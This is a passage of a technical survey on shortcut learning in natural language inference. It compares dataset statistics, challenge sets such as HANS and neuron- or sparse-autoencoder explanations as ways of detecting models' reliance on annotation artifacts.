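# Can Explanations of Neurons and Features Reveal Shortcuts Before Behavioral Tests Do? The Case of Natural Language Inference

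## Shortcuts in natural language inference, and what it means to find one early

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for how the truth of the first bears on the truth of the second. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine whether it is true. Researchers adopted the task as a test of language understanding because the system has to work out what the two sentences mean but do little else, with no documents to search or text to write.

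A model can also score well without working that out. In the standard datasets, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word *not* will often be right. Researchers have mostly found such shortcuts by studying the data and testing models on awkward examples. Another approach is to look inside the model and describe what its individual parts respond to. If some part becomes active whenever the hypothesis contains a negation, and pushes the answer toward contradiction, an observer might spot the shortcut from the description alone. The question is whether this works reliably and finds shortcuts sooner than the tests do.

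### One premise, three hypotheses

Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses, one for each label, could go with it:

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The example comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which gives the instructions shown to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, took part. Each saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original captions became the premises and the new ones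 the hypotheses, which made 570,152 pairs.

The workers never saw the photos, but they could imagine a single photo and assume that both sentences described the same scene. This assumption can change the label. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking, and is neutral toward it otherwise. Under the same assumption, the couch hypothesis counts as false because the same dogs cannot run and sit at once. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the pair's official label was whichever one at least three of the five people had picked.

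Captions describe short, concrete scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept SNLI's procedure but changed the premises. Its Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test data are split into a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five. The mismatched part tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of premises. It is a much weaker test of whether the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of hypotheses, because workers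 followed nearly the same instructions in every genre.

### The cues that workers left behind

Thinking up a sentence that is certainly false of a scene takes some effort, so people find quick ways to do it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces regularities in the hypotheses to such habits, and some of the habits to the example about the dogs. Workers who read that example could copy its methods, which were to turn dogs into "animals" and a field into "outdoors" to get an entailment, and to add a purpose, "to catch a stick", to get a neutral sentence.

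Negation words are the best-known kind of cue. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to deny part of it. Given "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote that the woman is *not* taking money for her sticks. So words like *not*, *no* and *nobody* come to signal contradiction.

Word overlap, by contrast, is a cue for entailment. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this pair right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. But as *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out, the same check wrongly gives "entailment" when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper introduces HANS, a challenge set built to catch models that follow this kind of rule. Such a rule gives the right label on half of the pairs in HANS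 and the wrong label on the other half.

Various other cues appear in the hypothesis alone. For example, the neutral hypothesis for the bamboo caption adds that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and a purpose clause like this hints at "neutral" whatever the premise is. To measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label, researchers use a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested without the premises. This baseline also picks up negation, but it cannot pick up words shared by the premise and hypothesis because the premise is missing from its input.

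### Artifacts and shortcuts

All of these cues are artifacts, meaning regularities in a dataset that predict the label without being part of the task. Artifacts can exist even if every example is correct. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of examples, which contains too many contradictions of one kind and too few of others.

A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns in training and that relies on an artifact. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) but fail on data that differ from it systematically (out-of-distribution). In the paper's toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner of a picture, and moons in the other two corners. A network could sort these pictures by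 shape or by position, and more pictures of the same kind would not reveal which rule it uses, because both give the same answer. A picture with a star in a moon's corner would reveal it, because there the two rules give different answers.

An artifact in the training data makes a shortcut plausible but does not prove that a model has learned it. Training rewards correct labels, and as McCoy and colleagues note, it gives a model little pressure to learn anything harder if a cue already yields those labels. But while a classifier that never receives the premise has to use artifacts, a model that receives both sentences can use them without having to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a successful hypothesis-only baseline does not show that models trained on the same data ignore the premise.

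Models can also rely on a shortcut to different degrees. A model might treat *not* as weak evidence for contradiction and ignore it when the premise supports another label. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance in image models. They take images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some other class, add the cue, and count how often the model switches to the class associated with it. Adding a hospital's tag to an X-ray doesn't change the correct label, but adding *not* to a hypothesis usually does. A fair test in language therefore needs hypotheses such as "The dogs are not asleep", which contains a negation but still follows from the premise about the field.

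### Neurons, features and their descriptions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, one layer after another. A neuron is the part of the network that produces one of these numbers. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. In language models, the term usually means a hidden unit of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, the blocks made up of such units, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and in the simplest convention the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

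Many neurons seem to respond to several different concepts, which makes them harder to describe. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this explanation, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activations, and the directions overlap slightly. From here on, "feature" means one such direction.

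Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the arithmetic for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. If *x* is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,W_i$$

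where *b* is a constant, *W<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)*, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimizes the squared error between *x* and its approximation, plus a penalty that grows with the total amount of feature activity:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert W_i\rVert$$

The penalty pushes most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* to zero, so a few features have to account for each input. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers don't have to supply a list of concepts in advance, which is much of the method's appeal for finding unsuspected shortcuts.

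A drawback of SAE features is that each is a learned approximation of something in the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. This means, as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out, that when a feature stays inactive on an input that fits its description, the description may be wrong or the feature itself may be defective, and it is hard to tell which.

Researchers again disagree about whether to study neurons or features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic tangled image model, and that most neurons are interpretable after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also argue for studying neurons in language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest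 looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

A unit-level explanation is a statement of which inputs activate a unit, for instance "the hypothesis contains a negation word". A person can write one after reading the texts that activate the unit most, and a language model can do the same for many units. A search program can also assemble one as a logical formula. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applies this method to an NLI model.

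### From a description to a warning

Suppose a unit in an NLI model has the description "negation in the hypothesis". This description counts as a warning of a shortcut only if several conditions hold.

The description of a unit has to be accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) requires the unit to fire on all the test inputs that its description picks out, and on no others. A unit described as detecting negation would fail this standard if it stayed silent on "Nobody is outside", or if it fired on "The pets are sitting on a couch", which contains no negation. The second failure would change the diagnosis, because the unit might be firing for contradictions in general, and a sound NLI model might well have such a unit. Descriptions can also be too coarse. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a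 feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt".

The model has to use the unit in its prediction. Information is encoded if an observer can read it from the activations, but the model uses it only if changing it changes the output. Researchers can test this by switching the unit off (ablation). They can also run the model on a hypothesis without a negation, insert the activation the unit had on a hypothesis with one, and see whether the answer moves toward contradiction (patching). Finding a negation unit proves little by itself, because a model that understands sentences must represent *not* somewhere. Templeton and colleagues give a similar caution about deception features, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying.

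The use also has to cause errors on inputs that matter. The model has a fault if the unit leads it to label "The dogs are not asleep" a contradiction of the premise about the field. But if the unit raises the score for contradiction and other parts of the network outweigh it whenever the premise supports the hypothesis, the model gets the pair right and there is little to fix. Which inputs matter depends on what people want the model for, so we can't determine that by inspecting activations.

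This last requirement is in a way a behavioral test, because somebody has to run the inputs or have good grounds to predict what would happen. So a unit-level explanation cannot replace behavioral evidence altogether. It might reveal a shortcut earlier, but "earlier" is ambiguous.

### Three senses of "before"

People who study model internals often say they hope to detect or predict model behavior early. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) lists predicting problem behaviors before anyone discovers them "in the wild" as one of the field's motives. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens in training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape later models. For NLI shortcuts, it helps to separate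 three claims.

One claim is that an explanation can reveal a shortcut before anyone has thought of the test. HANS exists because its makers already suspected that models relied on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. An explanation would be early in this sense if it gave that suspicion to someone who did not have it. Adebayo and colleagues frame their study around such a person, an engineer who receives an X-ray model and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. Hindsight makes this claim hard to establish, because anyone who has read about negation artifacts will recognize a negation unit, and a search over a fixed list of concepts can only return concepts that someone thought to include.

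A different claim is that an explanation can reveal a shortcut before anyone has seen an input on which the model fails. People may already suspect the shortcut, but they have only ordinary pairs, on which it gives the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues simulate a related case, in which a practitioner can inspect only inputs that lack the cue. In NLI, the cue is usually common in the available data, but there are no pairs in which it points to the wrong label.

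The most literal claim is that, during training, signs of the shortcut appear inside the model before the failure does. For example, a unit might begin to track negation well before the model starts to err on a challenge set. To check this, researchers need to save copies of the model at many points in training, then inspect the units and run the challenge set on each copy. A study of the finished model alone cannot show which appeared first.

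A shortcut can be found early in one sense but not in another. For example, a researcher who already knows about the negation shortcut might spot the relevant unit in a half-trained model. That would be early in training, but it would not help anyone who had not already thought of negation. Later sections state which sense of "early" their evidence applies to.

### Misses and false alarms

A method for detecting shortcuts misses one when it fails to flag a shortcut that the model relies on. It raises a false alarm when it flags a shortcut that the model does not rely on.

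Both definitions presuppose an independent way to know what the model relies on. To establish this, Adebayo and colleagues plant cues in the training data and measure the switching rate described above. They count a model as relying on the cue if the rate is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compare explanations of the two kinds of model. If the explanations look alike on inputs without the cue, a practitioner who has only such inputs will probably miss the problem. If they look alike on inputs with the cue, the normal model is likely to cause a false alarm. The comparison excludes models between the two thresholds, although partial reliance may well be the usual case outside the laboratory.

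For unit-level explanations, a false alarm can come from a wrong description, from a unit that the model does not use, or from a unit that it uses harmlessly. As an extreme case, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned shortcut "found" in it is a false alarm. A shortcut may be missed because it is spread over many units, because the SAE has no feature for it, or because nobody reads the right description among thousands of others.

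An evaluation has to count false alarms and misses together, because a method that flags every unit will never miss a shortcut. The older methods also make both kinds of error. A hypothesis-only baseline leads to a false alarm if someone concludes from it that a model ignores the premise when the model actually uses it, and a challenge set misses any shortcut that its examples don't trigger.

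## Evidence from the training data: hypothesis-only baselines and word statistics

Researchers can look for artifacts as soon as a dataset exists. They can train a small classifier on the hypotheses alone or count how often each word occurs with each label. Neither method requires the model being studied, so researchers can use both before they start training it, which is earlier than they could learn anything by inspecting its units. Unit-level explanations therefore add something only if they reveal what these simple analyses miss.

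### How much the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText as their hypothesis-only baseline. This off-the-shelf classifier treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 35.4% and 35.2%. Its accuracy was only slightly lower on the mismatched part's unfamiliar genres, as expected from the shared instructions.

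Hypothesis-only accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the data. For SNLI, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7%, while Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, reached 72% with BERT, a pretrained language model. A baseline's score is therefore a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

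Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their classifier clearly beat the majority rate on six of them and predicted the most common label every time on the other four. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MNLI. These were the only two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

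FN+, one of the six, was made by replacing a word in each premise with a possible paraphrase. Bad replacements often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the hypotheses by hand. Among those that the classifier correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. The classifier had probably learned to detect bad grammar, a cue that a list of suspicious words would not have revealed.

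### Which words give it away

A baseline's score does not identify the cues. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a label *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. But a word that occurs only once is always perfectly associated with one label. To keep such words off the top of the list, Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the raw counts by adding 100 to them.

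The following counts are invented, with each label making up a third of the data. The PMI between a word and a label is then the logarithm of three times the share of the word's uses that occur with that label.

| Word (invented counts) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Label scored | PMI, raw | PMI, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 10 | 590 | Contradiction | 1.08 | 0.83 |
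| zebra | 0 | 0 | 3 | Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| for | 9,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 | Neutral | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Without smoothing, "zebra" outranks "nobody" because of just three sentences. With 100 added to each cell, "nobody" has 690 of its 900 counts in contradictions. That share is 2.3 times one third, so its score is the natural logarithm of 2.3, or 0.83. "Zebra" has 103 of 303, almost exactly a third, so its score falls to nearly zero.

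In the real data, the words most associated with entailment are general or approximate, such as *animal*, *instrument*, *outdoors* and *least* (from "at least"). Neutral hypotheses are associated with details that the premise does not settle, such as *tall*, *sad* and *favorite*, and with explanations using *because*. Contradictions are associated with the familiar negation words, but also with *sleeping*, which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and *cat*, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

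Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Even words that strongly predict a label can be rare. Gururangan and colleagues reported that "nobody" appears in about 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions. That figure looks too low, because Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 592 uses in a sample of 133,629 pairs, 93% of them in contradictions, which works out at a little over 1% of contradictions. Even at 1%, a model that learned only this cue would barely improve its overall accuracy. The word "least" is rarer, with 78 uses in the same sample, 92% of them in entailments. When Proebsting and Poliak restricted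 a simple classifier to SNLI's ten most informative words, it did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

The 67% therefore comes from many small cues, and a model trained on SNLI could have learned many small shortcuts. Finding one unit for one cue, such as the neuron for "nobody" that Mu and Andreas describe, reveals only a small part of the label information in the hypotheses.

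Word counts can also reveal a shortcut before anyone has thought of a test for it. *Cat* appears near the top of the list whether or not anyone suspected it, although someone still has to decide what to count. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, counted short phrases, including ones with gaps, and found, for example, that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier that used these phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words.

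### When a correlation counts as an artifact

Some words predict the label for reasons that seem legitimate. In SPR, another of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result for any model. Many SPR hypotheses are sentences like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues do not consider this strictly wrong, since general knowledge is part of understanding language.

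Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label on its own. They argue that language understanding is such a task, so any correlation between one word and a label is an artifact. For example, "amazing" tends to occur in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can be sarcastic or negated and judges the whole sentence. In their view, the correlation reflects what people tend to write, and a model that exploits it has learned those habits instead of the language.

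This criterion is easy to apply, and it suits NLI because the label is supposed to describe a relation between two sentences. But it also classifies some useful knowledge as an artifact, including the knowledge that makes "The campaign was sentient" implausible. Gururangan and colleagues raise a similar concern that deleting all the easy examples might stop a model from learning that "animal" is a more general term than "dog".

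Gardner and colleagues also show how mild human habits produce such correlations. Take a task with two equally common labels, and suppose that writers discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which a certain word occurs with the less expected label. All the examples with the expected label survive, along with 1 − *r* of the others, so the expected label's share among examples with the word becomes

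$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If writers discard half of the unexpected examples, the share of expected examples rises from one half to two thirds. Collecting more data from the same writers makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those uses that have the label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected by chance, one third for SNLI. In the invented table, *z* is about 34 for "nobody", 24 for "for" and 2.4 for "zebra". Because the test covers 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold of roughly 5. "For" is well above it, although it ranks far down the list by PMI. In the real SNLI data, "for" and "to" have the highest *z* for the neutral label.

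These mild cues seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a version of the pretrained model ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, the model assigned a higher average probability to that label when given the 50 words with the highest *z* for it than when given the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

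### Datasets that language models wrote

Language models now write much of the data that crowdworkers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the hypotheses they wrote. The BERT classifier scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Ten words were enough to classify more than 60% of each model's hypotheses.

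In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Checking examples one at a time would therefore have suggested that GPT-4's data were slightly better, even though their artifacts were much stronger.

Those models date from 2023 and were not told to avoid artifacts. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) took many more precautions with a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. They told GPT-5.2 not to form contradictions by adding "not", to keep the three hypotheses for a premise within four words of each other in length, and to avoid words such as "might" and "always". They then discarded or regenerated any pair that either a word-based classifier or an existing NLI model classified correctly. Only about 2% of 23,712 pairs passed the first round. The finished dataset has a normal part of 1,443 examples that passed without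 regeneration and a hard part of 717 regenerated examples.

Chomphooyod and colleagues tested for three kinds of leftover cue, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

| Method of guessing the label | Before filtering | Normal part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank hypotheses by words shared with the premise | 57.0% | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| Rank hypotheses by length | 51.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
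| Give a language model the hypothesis only | – | 21–24% | 23–29% |

The filtering reduced the length cue in the normal part but not in the hard part, where Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the higher score to an excess of entailments. They take the hypothesis-only scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, as evidence that simple artifacts are gone. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they apparently prompted two existing language models instead of training a classifier on the hypotheses, so the models had no chance to learn patterns specific to the dataset. A model that mostly answers "neutral" when the premise is missing would also score low, whatever cues the hypotheses contain.

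### Cues that need both sentences

Ranking by shared words still scored 54% on SEA-NLI's normal part, and a hypothesis-only classifier could not have found that cue. Gururangan and colleagues found a similar cue in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Researchers can count shared words without training an NLI model, but they must first think to check for this cue.

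Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example of a shortcut that requires both sentences. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the pair determined the label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word was equally common under every label, so a classifier that received only one sentence would learn nothing from its code word. A model that received both could identify the label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

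They then looked for a natural example in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. For instance, given the extra word "camera", it now correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, presumably because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. A person could not reasonably infer a contradiction from that one word.

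A baseline can also miss cues in the hypothesis. On the SICK dataset, Poliak and colleagues' classifier did no better than the majority rate. Yet in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) found that a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI ranked SICK's labels better than chance, with a score of 0.625, where 0.5 is chance. The same model was close to chance on another dataset, JOCI, and a model trained on MNLI's hypotheses did worse than chance on JOCI. A shortcut that helps on one dataset can therefore be useless or harmful on another.

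### What trained models do with the cues

To connect the cues to actual models, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called a pair "easy" if fastText had labeled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" otherwise. They then tested three leading NLI models of the time, which received both sentences:

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI matched easy | MNLI matched hard |
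|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguity. The models got most of the hard pairs right, whereas a model that copied fastText's guesses would have got every one wrong. Later models did better on the hard part of SNLI. Liu and colleagues report 82.7% for RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT.

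A more direct test is to keep the hypothesis and change the premise so that the label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she rides it in a desert. They rewrote the premise to put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which turned the contradiction into an entailment. They made 300 such edits to SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly.

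RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% of cases when the label changed from neutral to entailment. So the model usually used the premise, but often failed to label a hypothesis that had looked neutral as entailed, even when the new premise supported it. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call hypothesis-only baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) treats such baselines with the same caution in a study of AI systems that judge where other AI agents went wrong.

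How much models rely on such cues also varies by dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one, which should make the correct answer neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had first labeled entailment or contradiction. Across twelve models trained on MNLI, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. For models trained on RTE, an older dataset with much weaker hypothesis-only cues, it was at least 97%. But it was also more than 97% for models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with strong cues in the questions alone, so the strength of the cues in a dataset was a poor guide to how much a model relied on them.

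Elazar and colleagues then retrained one model, T5-large, on MNLI with extra pairs that had random premises and the label "neutral". The rate at which the model changed its answer in response to a new premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI's ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%. Ordinary accuracy therefore did not reveal that the original model often ignored a change of premise.

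## Evidence from behavior: challenge sets and edited inputs

Elazar and colleagues swapped in random premises, which could show that a model ignored a change of premise but not which rule it followed instead. To identify the rule, researchers use challenge sets, in which a suspected shortcut and correct reasoning lead to different answers. Researchers need only a model's answers for this test, so they can use the same set with any NLI system. Challenge sets are the method to compare against when judging whether unit-level explanations reveal shortcuts earlier.

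### How HANS works

HANS targets three shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment":

| Shortcut | When the model answers "entailment" | Pair on which this is wrong | MNLI training pairs for | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
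| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The shortcuts are nested, because every complete part of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. The counts from McCoy and colleagues are nested in the same way.

These counts explain why a model might learn the shortcuts. Lexical overlap gives the right answer on 89% of the MNLI training pairs to which it applies. The 261 exceptions might not stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by adding another shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction.

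McCoy and colleagues built HANS from ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A template such as "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" specifies the grammar but not the words. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so that a model could not reject a sentence such as "The doctor paid the actor" just because it sounded odd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a non-entailed pair is neutral or contradictory.

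### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in order, SPINN uses a parse of each sentence, and BERT is the pretrained model.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
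| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that guessed on these pairs would score about 50%, so scores near zero point to a systematic error. But a model that always answered "entailment" would show the same pattern. HANS alone cannot distinguish such a model from one that uses an overlap shortcut, because every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise. The MNLI scores show that these four models do not always answer "entailment".

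BERT's accuracy varies widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on 39% of the non-entailed pairs with conjunctions, such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It was right on none of the pairs whose hypothesis swapped the subject and object. It got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis repeated the *if* clause of a conditional, but none when the hypothesis repeated the main clause. The description "BERT uses lexical overlap" is therefore too coarse to predict its answers.

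The swaps also show why researchers must distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT can tell subjects from objects, and conclude that BERT had not learned from MNLI to apply this knowledge to inference. Someone who found units for "subject" and "object" inside BERT might wrongly expect it to handle swaps.

People also make mistakes on these pairs. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% right, compared with 92% for MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists got 97% of the pairs right. But the workers did about equally well on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) pairs, so they were probably not using the same shortcuts as the models.

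McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs of the same kinds to MNLI's training data, increasing it by about 8%, and BERT scored 100% on HANS. BERT could still have learned a new shortcut, however. In another run, they left out entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", but kept non-entailed ones. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. On a separate set of sentences comparing people or animals, training on the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

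### Stress tests and contrast sets

Other researchers edit existing examples. In 2018, a year before HANS, Naik and colleagues published "stress tests" for NLI, most of which add words that do not affect the correct label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes the edits and applies them to later models. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which should mislead a model that treats *not* as a sign of contradiction. The overlap test adds "and true is true".

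The extra words in the overlap test are usually absent from the premise, so they reduce the overlap and expose models that wrongly stop predicting "entailment" when overlap is low. HANS instead exposes models that wrongly predict "entailment" when overlap is complete. People rarely write sentences like those in the stress tests, so a model might fail because the input is strange.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, keep the sentences natural. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples, usually ones that change the correct label. Srikanth and Rudinger used the same idea when they moved the girl and her ox to the Sahara. But someone has to decide what to change and write every edit.

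### An automated search for cues

In all of these methods, people choose what to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to make much of that choice. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a description and a short computer program, or rule, that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the two sentences share more than two distinct words.

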